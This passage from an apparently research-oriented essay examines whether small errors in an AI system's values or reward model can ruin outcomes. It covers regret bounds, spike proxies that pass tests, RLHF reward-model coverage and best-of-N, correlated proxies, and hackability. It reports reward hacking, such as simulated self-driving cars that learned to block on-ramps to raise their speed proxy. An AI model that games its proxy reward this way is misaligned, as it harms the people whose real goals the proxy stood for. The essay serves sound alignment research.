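The alignment researcher John Wentworth used the 2e bound in a comment on a later essay by Carlsmith about value fragility. He argued that the essay had missed the important point that Goodhart problems concern generalization, not approximation. A proxy that is roughly right everywhere does no great harm. In real Goodhart failures, he said, the proxy works well within some region but is not even a good approximation far outside it.

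He had made the same point in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, where he also mentioned a loophole. Larger errors are sometimes tolerable in states that score very low on both functions, depending on the environment and the optimizer's capability. Suppose a proxy gives Empty a score of 6 instead of 0 and is otherwise correct. An agent that can reach Flourishing for certain still does so. But if it has to choose between Modest for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Flourishing and a 20 per cent chance of Empty, the gamble's expected proxy score is 9.2 and Modest's is 9. The agent therefore gambles, although the gamble's expected true utility is only 8.

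Tyre objected that lots of Goodhart failures seem to be about approximation. At 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, so he shifted to lighter, faster books and got very little of what he cared about. He wouldn't describe this as a metric failing to generalize to the edge case of easy books.

I think Tyre's example leaves the theorem intact but weakens the slogan. Page count greatly overrated light books, so it was never uniformly close to what he wanted, but light books are not unusual. The bound implies that a large loss requires a large error *somewhere*. The claim that the large errors lie far from familiar cases is separate and empirical. The subset proxies of the previous section don't fit that claim well either, because a proxy that ignores beauty can be badly wrong about an ordinary ugly town.

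In a follow-up to his comment on Carlsmith, Wentworth wrote that two agents may disagree about what would satisfy the first agent's values in extreme, unfamiliar conditions. In the hard version of this problem, there may be no privileged answer even according to the first agent. The 2e bound assumes that true utility has a definite value in every state. If human values don't determine how good some bizarre future is, a proxy's error there is undefined.

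### Small compared with what?

In the dialogue, Tyre took an approximation to be a function off by no more than some "reasonably-sized" constant. It is hard to say what size is reasonable, because utility has no natural unit. As Neth notes, decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to positive affine transformations, so if u represents someone's values, au + b does too, for any positive a and any b. Multiplying both true utility and the proxy by a thousand makes e a thousand times larger without changing what any agent does.

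In their finite worlds, Cross and colleagues set 0 as the worst imaginable outcome and 1 as the best. In their continuous worlds, they rescale each value function so that it reaches 0 in some possible state and 1 in another. On either scale, if an approximation is off by at most 0.01 in every state, the state that maximizes it is at most 0.02 worse than the true optimum.

But value fragility is a claim about losing nearly all value, so we should probably compare the error e with the gap between the best future and a worthless one, not with the full range. Suppose the best future is worth 10, an empty universe 0, and the worst future, full of suffering, −9,990. Errors of 5 points are only 0.05 per cent of the full range, but they can make an empty universe score as high as the best future.

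That gap could be enormous if the best futures are worth far more than anything in the data. Suppose every situation that people have ever judged is worth between 0 and 1, and the best future is worth a million. A proxy that levelled off at 1 could match all those judgements exactly but undervalue the best future by almost a million. An agent that maximized this proxy might choose a world worth 1. It would then lose 99.9999 per cent of the attainable value, even though that world would be as good as any that people have known.

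Errors can also grow in proportion to utility. If true utility is never negative and the proxy is always within a fraction r of it, an argument like the one above shows that maximizing the proxy achieves at least (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the best attainable utility. With errors of up to 10 per cent, that is about 82 per cent. This version doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it still needs a meaningful zero.

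The comparison also depends on which options the agent has. If the best future is worth a million, an error of 1 per cent of that is 10,000, enough to scramble the ranking of every situation in human history. An agent that can reach the best future still loses at most 2 per cent, but one that can reach only those historical situations might pick the worst of them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an error is small compared with the largest reward but huge compared with what the agent can achieve. The agent moves between a common state with no reward, an instrumental goal that gives −1 per step, and a terminal goal that gives a large reward M. The instrumental goal is useful only for reaching the terminal goal, and going to the terminal goal then commits the agent to a very long stay in the common state. If the proxy mistakenly gives M/20 for each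 step at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Suppose M is 1,000 and the stay in the common state lasts 100,000 steps. The best attainable average is then about 0.01 per step. The proxy's error at the instrumental goal is 51, which is about 5 per cent of M but roughly 5,000 times the best average.

### Errors in rewards and errors in value estimates

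Agents that collect rewards step by step can also be approximately right about different things. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent uses a *discount factor* of 0.99, so that each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent. The most it can collect is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the proxy's error on each reward is at most 0.01, its error on the total for any course of action is at most 1. An agent that plans perfectly with this proxy therefore loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

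Many agents don't compare whole courses of action. They rely on an estimate of the *optimal value function*, which gives, for each state, the total discounted reward available from there to an agent that acts perfectly. A *greedy* agent looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if these estimates are wrong by at most e in every state, the greedy agent's loss is at most

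2γe/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. For e = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198. Since the agent can't lose more than 100, this guarantees nothing, even though the estimates are wrong by at most 1 per cent of the range.

The extra factor arises because the agent uses its faulty estimates at every step. Let L be the agent's loss in the state where that loss is largest. The action it chose there looked at least as good as the best one, so taking that action once and acting perfectly afterwards would lose at most 2γe. But the agent keeps using its faulty estimates, so from the next step on it can lose up to L again, which discounting reduces to γL. Therefore L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

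The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* say the bound is quite likely loose. It may be loose in typical problems, but a world with two states attains it. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.01, or collect 1 and move to the second state, where it receives 1 per step forever. Both states have an optimal value of 100. If the agent estimates them at 100.5 and 99.5, staying and leaving both look worth 99.505, so it may stay, and it faces the same tie at the next step. If it stays every time, always expecting to leave later, it ends up with a total of 1 instead of 100. An error of 0.5 in each estimate can therefore lead to a loss of 99.

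Singh and Yee concluded that small errors in value estimates cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance if the discount factor is not too close to 1. They also warned that a small loss in discounted reward does not necessarily mean the agent came close to succeeding. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.001 now, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost no discounted reward.

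An agent with approximately human values is therefore much better protected if it is nearly right about how good each moment is than if it is equally close, relative to the range, about how promising each situation is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a greedy agent's estimates of how promising each situation is must be accurate to about 0.01 out of 100 for the same guarantee of losing at most 2.

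### Can anyone guarantee closeness everywhere?

In an informal presentation of their work, Cross and colleagues accept that uniform closeness rules out the most severe failures as e shrinks, but they reply that nobody could feasibly guarantee uniform closeness. A proxy that is close on average can still have a spike in a tiny region. That spike can drastically increase the largest difference between the proxy and the function it approximates, and a test that samples states can easily miss it.

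Mathematical work on neural networks supports this reply. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, asked how many sampled values an algorithm needs to reconstruct an unknown function that a ReLU network (a standard type of neural network) of a given size can compute. To guarantee a small error at every input for every such function, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. For 15 inputs, 7 layers and coefficients of limited size, guaranteeing an accuracy of 1/1024 takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This holds even if the algorithm chooses its samples cleverly.

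Guaranteeing average accuracy takes far fewer samples, because the number needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

Their theorem applies when the algorithm knows only that the target belongs to the class. The task is easy for some other classes. For instance, m samples exactly determine any polynomial in one variable of degree less than m. Guaranteeing that an approximation is uniformly close to human values would therefore require knowledge of the structure of those values, not just many examples.

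*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures a similar obstacle in bits. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward function. That number depends on the assumed probability distribution over true reward functions, because a proxy's information is the uncertainty it removes.

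A less demanding guarantee would cover only the policies the agent can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replaces the fixed e with a limit that may grow with the distance between an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and a base policy. If the agent can reach only policies within a certain distance, the 2e argument applies to those policies, with e set to the limit at that distance. The paper notes that a limit always exists if rewards are bounded, but that it is useful only if it is still informative at the distances the agent can reach. When expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

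## What can go wrong when the approximation is close only on average?

Nobody can check a learned value function in every state, so researchers usually settle for a small average error on sampled cases. A proxy with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few rare states, and a maximizer will choose one of those states if the proxy rates it highest. Suppose the state of the world is a number x between 0 and 1 and true utility is 1 − x, so 0 is the best state and 1 is the worst. The proxy equals true utility up to x = 0.999, then rises linearly to 1.01 at x = 1. Its average error is about 0.0005. But an agent that maximizes the proxy picks x = 1, where true utility is 0, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

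A developer who compares the two functions at 1,000 random points has a 37 per cent chance of missing the faulty stretch. A narrower spike would be harder to find and would reduce the average error, but the regret would still be 1.

The example works only if the proxy changes very fast. If neither function could change by more than x does, an average error of 0.0005 would imply a largest error of at most about 0.045, and the 2e bound would limit the loss to 0.09. Smoothness helps much less in worlds with many dimensions. A bump half as wide as the world in every direction fills half of a one-dimensional world but less than 10⁻³⁰ of a hundred-dimensional one, where it barely affects the average error.

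### Passing a test, then optimizing

Cross and colleagues build a general model of this problem, in which researchers train an agent and use some test to make sure that its value function g resembles the human one, f. They then deploy the agent, and its power to shape the world grows without limit.

An *optimizer* in this model is a rule that turns a starting distribution over states into a new one, given g and a level of optimizing power k. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is as close as you like to its highest level. The expected value of g must also approach that level, which follows from the previous condition when values are bounded, as they are in all of the paper's results.

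One example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by eᵏᵍ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applied to the spike from a uniform starting distribution, it gives an expected true utility of 0.50 at k = 0, 0.90 at k = 10 and 0.98 at k = 300. Up to that point, the spike is too narrow to hold much probability. Someone who had seen only these results would have no reason to stop increasing k, but at k = 1,000 expected true utility is 0.04.

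Cross and colleagues ask how strict the test must be to exclude every catastrophic g. A g is catastrophic if optimizing it without limit always drives expected true utility to its minimum.

In the finite version, there are N states, and values run from 0 to 1. A proxy g passes the test if it disagrees with f in at most a fraction β of the states. By Theorem 4.1, if f is not constant and gives no state a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N. One such proxy gives the worst state a value of 1 and matches f everywhere else. If β is below 1/N, even one disagreement fails the test, so only f itself can pass.

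In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | **1.0** |

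The agent is wrong about one setting in four, so it passes any test with β of 1/4 or more, but with enough power it crashes the trains. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so excluding every catastrophic proxy would require a disagreement rate below about one in a million, which again means no errors.

The threshold is less strict when some states are perfect, meaning that people value them at exactly 1. In Theorem 4.2, which covers human value functions that take at least three different values, the threshold is (M + 1)/N, where M is the number of perfect states. No state can score above 1, so a perfect state that keeps its score under the proxy stays among the agent's top choices, and some optimizers will choose it. A proxy can therefore be catastrophic only if it is wrong about all M perfect states and also about the bad state whose score it raises.

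If people valued two trains going straight at 1 instead of 0.9, the threshold at the junction would rise from 1/4 to 1/2. But an agent that is wrong only about the crash would then score both settings at 1, so a Boltzmann optimizer that started with equal probabilities would crash the trains half the time, and another optimizer could crash them every time. The proxy still doesn't count as catastrophic, because the definition requires *every* optimizer to produce the worst outcome.

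### A spike for every test

In the continuous version, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions, f and its proxy g, are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. The proxy passes the test if, for a state drawn from a distribution with a probability density, f and g differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Theorem 5.1 states that for every f and every positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

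The proof starts by trimming f slightly at both ends, so that its values run from λ to 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. This changes no value by more than the tolerance, so the test can't detect it. Next, Cross and colleagues pick a state b where f is 0 and add a thin spike that rises to 1 at b. They also add a thin downward spike somewhere else, because the proxy has to reach 0 in some state. Both spikes can be narrow enough that the test lands in them with probability less than β. Since b is now the only state with a score of 1, any optimizer eventually concentrates probability around b, where f is close to 0 because f is continuous.

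Perfect states gave protection in the finite world because a proxy had to be wrong about every one of them, and each error counted against it. The trimming removes that protection, because with a tolerance of any size a proxy can score all of them slightly too low and still pass the test.

The theorem needs the test distribution to have a density, so no single state has a positive probability of being tested. If f had only one worst state and the researchers always tested that one, no passing proxy could be fully catastrophic. But the proxy's spike could be right next to the tested state, and unlimited optimization would then lead to a state almost as bad.

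### How large an error can rare options hide?

Developers of language models face this problem in practice. They often train a *reward model*, a learned proxy that scores responses, on people's judgements of sampled responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The samples come from a *base distribution*, the responses that the language model gives before this optimization.

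Let s² be the reward model's mean squared error over the base distribution. A response with probability q contributes q times its squared error to that average, so its error can be at most s/√q. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and s is 0.01. The error on a response that makes up 1 per cent of samples is then at most 0.1. For a response that appears once in 10,000 samples, the limit is 1, the entire range of rewards.

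So a training distribution is safe if every option the agent might later choose is common enough in it. If we want to rule out errors above 0.1 in this example, every option needs a probability of at least 1 per cent, and at most 100 options can have that. A language model has far more possible responses, so a low average error guarantees almost nothing about the error on most individual responses.

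Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, extend this reasoning from single responses to whole policies. Their *coverage coefficient* C is the average, over the responses a policy gives, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base distribution. A policy identical to the base has C = 1, and a policy that always gives the same response, with base probability q, has C = 1/q. They prove that for any selection algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error s for which the algorithm's true reward is at least ¼s√C below that of some policy with coefficient at most C. With s = 0.01 and C = 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

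More data doesn't necessarily help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward model that has exactly the right form and only needs to learn its parameters from people's comparisons. As the number of comparisons grows, the standard estimate converges to the truth when its error is measured on the kinds of comparisons in the data. Yet for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems where an agent that maximizes the estimated reward falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average. An agent that lowers its reward estimates for options the data barely cover avoids this, and its shortfall shrinks as the data grow.

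The simplest way to optimize a reward model is *best-of-N*, which draws N responses from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model scores every other response correctly. The reward model's s is then 0.01. With N = 10, best-of-N returns the worthless response about 0.1 per cent of the time. With N = 1,000 it does so about 10 per cent of the time, and with N = 100,000 almost always. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the regret grows with N, roughly in proportion to s√N.

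### What regularization changes

*Regularization* penalizes an agent for moving away from the base distribution. Huang and colleagues use a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence, C − 1. With the right penalty strength, the regret relative to any policy with coefficient C is at most a constant times s√C, which matches their lower bound, and drawing more samples can't push performance below this guarantee. But because both bounds grow with √C, even the best possible algorithm may miss most of the value of the best responses if they are very rare in the base distribution.

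RLHF usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, the same quantity that measured the loss in the logarithmic budget. If an agent always gives a response with base probability 1/10,000, this divergence is only about 9.2, while √C is 100. The largest error that can go undetected on such a response grows with √C, so a penalty that grows only logarithmically may be too weak to offset it.

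Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from correlation instead of average error. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r over the situations a base policy encounters. We can then split the proxy into a part that tracks true reward and an unrelated remainder. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, the agent's true improvement is at least

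(1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, here equal to C − 1 for the situations the agent encounters. The square root is the most that the remainder could have added to the proxy score. Suppose r is 0.9 and the agent always ends up in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the base policy's experience. Then χ² is 99, and the proxy has to improve by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement.

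Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other traffic. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Cars trained on the proxy alone learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The true score fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,400. With a chi-squared penalty, it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 of cars trained on the true reward. In a pandemic simulator, the best of the penalties they tried produced only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward. They report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only the proxy could not identify.

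*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by optimizing for the worst case among true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The guarantee covers every such reward, so it needs no measure over them, but it does require the true reward to have that correlation.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The results so far show that some proxies are terrible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about nearly all proxies, but for a much weaker property. It calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

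Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as cleaning each room is all-or-nothing.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Compare cleaning only the attic with cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90 per cent. The first plan has the higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but the second has the higher true reward, 1.9 against 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every stochastic policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

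The proof is simplest for policies that can depend on the past. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is indifferent between all policies. Take one policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and mix the two policies by following the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures under the first reward function and with one under the second. If those two mixtures differed, one halfway between them would beat the policy under one function and lose to it under the other. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two functions rank all policies identically.

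Considering only policies within some margin of the best doesn't help, because the same result holds for those policies. But if the agent has only finitely many policies, and they don't all lead to the same behaviour, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't assign all policies the same value.

Being hackable implies very little about how much an agent would lose. In the four-state world, Proxy 3 gives Modest 5 points instead of 9, which causes no regret but still makes the proxy hackable. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Flourishing and a 40 per cent chance of Empty is worth 6 under both functions, so it scores higher than Modest on the proxy but lower on true utility. Even a proxy that gave Modest 8.99 points would be hackable, because it would misrank gambles worth between 8.99 and 9. By the 2e bound, maximizing that proxy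 can't lose more than 0.02.

Training may also never reach the two misranked policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy undervalues doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive and say that reward hacking occurs only when an agent optimized for a correlated proxy does worse than the base policy. If the base policy picks among the four states at random, it gets an average true utility of 5, and Proxies 1 and 2 are hackable in this narrower sense but Proxy 3 is not.

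### From some proxies to most

The results about spikes, like the theorem about tradeoff proxies, show only that bad proxies exist, not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spikes as not particularly natural, and expect that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. They suggest estimating the risk with a probability distribution over proxies that favours simple functions, but note that the estimate would depend on how one measures simplicity.

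The railway junction shows that a disastrous error can be possible but rare. Suppose we pick one of the four settings at random and replace the agent's value for it with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if we pick the crash and its new value is above 0.9, which happens one time in 40. Three times out of four, the error causes no loss.

In a larger world, proxies that pass a stricter test can fail much more often. Suppose there are a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9, and a proxy scores them all correctly except for 1,000 randomly chosen states, which get random scores between 0 and 1. The disagreement rate is now at most 0.1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at the junction. But the chance that none of the 1,000 random scores exceeds 0.9 is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the agent almost certainly picks a state with a wrong score. On average, that state is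 worth as much as one picked at random. If nearly all states are worthless, nearly all proxies of this kind will lead the agent to a worthless state.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which real errors seldom are. For example, a designer who forgets about consciousness misjudges a huge number of states in the same direction. A claim about most proxies therefore needs a distribution over whole patterns of error, restricted to those that would pass the developers' test.

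It also needs a threshold for how large a loss counts as ruinous, and a level of optimizing power. Skalse and colleagues similarly propose, for hackability, ignoring misrankings that cause a loss below some margin and weighting the rest by how likely they are to come up in training. With the spike at x = 1, the outcome depends on the level of power, since the same proxy yields 98 per cent of the attainable utility at k = 300 and 4 per cent at k = 1,000.

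## Over which set of errors would most of them be ruinous?

Yudkowsky's examples leave open which errors count as small and how to weight them. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's complaint that the examples are all rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. She wasn't convinced that nearly any gap between a description and what is truly good would lose everything, and guessed that values learned from data would have milder errors than values written by hand. She also thought the argument assumed that an AI takes over the world quickly and keeps its first values forever.

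Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the discussion that followed, thought people were debating a proposition that nobody had fully stated. He treats fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when we perturb the motives of the main agents, given a starting point and the dynamics. The dynamics are everything that turns motives into outcomes, including how hard an agent optimizes and who can correct it. Two people can agree on which errors are small and still disagree about fragility if one imagines a single superintelligent maximizer and the other imagines many weaker systems that keep one another in check. Turner therefore separated three questions: which errors are harmful under fixed dynamics, which dynamics tolerate a fixed set of errors, and which systems people will actually build.

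Wentworth preferred to leave the dynamics out because he wanted a question that people could answer once and reuse in many scenarios. He asked under which *distance metrics* (rules for measuring how far apart two things are) human values are fragile. He thought the relevant metric depends on the scenario. If one AI takes over, what matters is probably which things that AI represents as similar, and in an economy of AI-run companies it may be which outcomes are similarly profitable. Wentworth thought that values might not be very fragile when people judge distance by their own concepts, but he was sure that they are fragile under many mathematically simple metrics.

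The two ended up close to agreement. They would take the states that the dynamics can reach and ask how good the one that scores highest on the proxy is. Wentworth also sketched a possible criterion for fragility. Suppose that true utility near the best state is 10 − 100a² − 0.01b², where a and b measure how far the world is from that state in two respects. If the state that scores highest on the proxy is off by 0.1 in a, that lowers true utility by 1, while the same shift in b lowers it by 0.0001. If the reachable states differ only in b, even a shift of 10 lowers true utility by just 1. Wentworth said this toy model had a very long list of problems, and Turner hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

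A metric also can't replace a measure, because it determines which errors are small but not how to weight them. The candidates below determine both, and they lead to very different answers.

### Counting changes to a description

In both Yudkowsky's example of mutated bytes and the minus-sign example in *Formalizing the fragility of values*, the size of an error is how much it changes a written description. The obvious way to weight these errors is to treat all one-bit changes as equally likely.

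In the four-state world, the true utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0 are 1010, 1001, 0001 and 0000 in binary. Of the sixteen possible single-bit flips, twelve leave the maximizer's choice unchanged and four make it choose Modest instead of Flourishing, a loss of 1 point, so none is ruinous. If we add a seventeenth bit for the sign of the whole function, flipping it makes the maximizer choose Empty, so one of the seventeen possible flips is ruinous.

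A shorter description could just name the state to aim for, with 00 for Flourishing, 01 for Replay, 10 for Empty and 11 for Modest. Both one-bit errors are then ruinous. Without errors, a maximizer does the same thing under all three descriptions, so only the encoding explains the difference. Short encodings tend to be more fragile because they have no redundancy. We can make any description more robust by writing each bit three times and taking a majority vote, so that no single flip has any effect.

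So the claim that value falls off rapidly as a description mutates is partly a claim about the language of the description. If one of the 8,000 bits in Yudkowsky's 1000-byte specification were a sign bit, it would account for only one in 8,000 of the single-bit errors. If each bit flipped with a probability of 5 per cent, the sign would flip 5 per cent of the time. That risk would be alarming, but to show that most errors would be ruinous, one would have to show that a large share of the other bits matter almost as much.

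Descriptions can also be close when the values aren't. Carlsmith mentions complete egoists, such as Bob, who wants good things only for Bob, and Sally, who wants them only for Sally. Written down, their values might differ by one name, yet each would be indifferent to the other's ideal future. Few people would call Sally's values a slightly wrong version of Bob's. Conversely, two long programs can compute the same function without sharing a line. Description length measures the distance between texts, so it is a useful measure of error only if the errors come from corrupting a text.

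### Random errors in many dimensions

A more geometric approach is to treat a value function as a list of weights and add random noise to each. Whether most errors are ruinous then depends heavily on how the noise scales with the weights.

Suppose a state is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, so that the possible states fill a ball of radius 1. True utility is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the squares of the weights u also add up to 1. The best state is u itself, which has a utility of 1, while the centre of the ball has a utility of 0. An agent with the weights u + δ picks the state on the surface in the direction of u + δ. The true utility of that state is the cosine of the angle between u and u + δ, so an error of 60 degrees halves the utility and an error of 90 degrees reduces it to 0.

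Now let each component of δ be an independent random number with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and the length of δ is close to 0.01√n. By Pythagoras, the cosine is then about

1/√(1 + 0.0001n)

The table compares this with noise that is 1 per cent of each weight, assuming for simplicity that all the weights are equal.

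| Number of dimensions | Value kept with noise of 0.01 per weight | Value kept with noise of 1 per cent of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 99.995% |

In 100 dimensions each weight is 0.1, so noise of 0.01 is a tenth of the weight, but in a million dimensions each weight is 0.001, and the same noise is ten times the weight. Most small errors in a complicated world are therefore ruinous in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand one, although both columns describe errors of about 0.01. The logarithmic budget behaved like the right-hand column, since weights within 20 per cent of the truth caused very little loss however many goods there were.

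Absolute noise does much of its damage through features that people don't care about. Suppose only 100 of the million features matter to people, with a weight of 0.1 each. Noise of 0.01 barely changes those weights, but it also gives tiny weights to the 999,900 irrelevant features. Together these outweigh the 100 that matter, and the agent still keeps only 10 per cent of the value. Noise proportional to each weight leaves a weight of zero at zero. A designer who worries about this kind of error should therefore check whether the learning process can give weight to irrelevant features, as well as whether it distorts the weights of relevant ones.

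All of this is consistent with the 2e bound. Here e, the largest gap between proxy and true utility anywhere in the ball, equals the length of δ. Small errors in every weight can therefore add up to a very large error in some states. The length of δ is about 0.1 in 100 dimensions but about 10 in a million dimensions, where the best state is worth only 1.

We could instead choose a maximum angle and weight all directions within it equally. The choice of limit would then largely determine the answer, because in high dimensions nearly all of those directions are close to the limit, and the typical error is almost as bad as the worst one allowed. In 1,000 dimensions with a limit of 60 degrees, only about one in 30,000 of the allowed directions is within 59 degrees of u, so nearly every error keeps just over half the value. With a limit of 10 degrees, nearly every error keeps about 98.5 per cent,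 and with a limit of 80 degrees, about 18 per cent.

### When one outcome is no guide to another

Random weights give similar states similar errors. A harsher measure assumes that the value of each outcome can't be inferred from the values of the others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, uses this assumption to prove a lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain.

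Their agent knows its environment, meaning the probability of each outcome under each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer supplies the proxy before anyone knows the environment. True rewards lie between −1 and 1 and depend only on the outcome. The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with random, untrained controls would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
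- *Primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function chosen in the same ignorance. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them.

Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where the first is much higher than the second. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. V must be at least b, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

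They also define the *attainability* of an outcome as the highest probability with which an informed agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent can attain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, the proxy must then contain at least

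(1/p) × D(V, b)

bits of information about the true reward. D is the relative entropy from the logarithmic budget, now measured in bits and applied to two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and b.

If V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, then D is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits.

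A simplified version shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose an outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and one outcome in a hundred is safe. One outcome in a million is attainable, but the designer can't know which. The designer could give the agent a long list of safe outcomes to go through until it finds one it can attain, which takes a million entries on average. Each entry takes about 6.6 bits to specify, since picking out one safe outcome means ruling out roughly 99 unsafe ones.

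The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. In the worked example, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is roughly the text of a short novel and hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They write that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

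But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. Reducing b from 0.01 to one in a million raises D from 2.3 bits to about 9. For D to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The formula counts only the bits needed to find a safe outcome, not the bits in a complete record of one, which may well fill terabytes. Very low attainability could still make the bound huge. With p at 10⁻¹⁸, the same thresholds would require about 290 million gigabytes.

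Even under this harsh measure, value falls only gradually when part of the specification goes missing. In the simplified version, an agent with a million safe outcomes on its list ends up safe about 64 per cent of the time. Deleting 5 per cent of the list lowers this to about 62 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky expected value to collapse after the loss of a few bytes. The decline is gradual because it is an average over environments. In any single environment, the agent either finds an attainable entry on the list or picks something unlisted that is almost certainly unsafe.

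The same averaging limits what the theorem implies about "most" errors. An expected reward of 0.45 is below a threshold of 0.5, but 45 per cent of cases could turn out perfectly while the rest are worthless. The bound also applies only to a very capable agent whose reward function is fixed in advance. The paper shows that a sufficiently constrained agent can exceed the contemporary value with a proxy that contains very little information.

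The main objection is that independent rewards make generalization impossible. Learning that a future full of happy people is good would give no information about the value of the same future with one more tree. Real values do allow generalization, and any system that learns values from examples depends on this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows some generalization. In this theorem, outcomes fall into known groups called *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell, where an agent attains a cell by reaching any outcome inside it.

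They argue that this may not reduce the bound by much. If the result of each policy is certain, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a cell is exactly as attainable as each of its members, so the factor 1/p stays the same.

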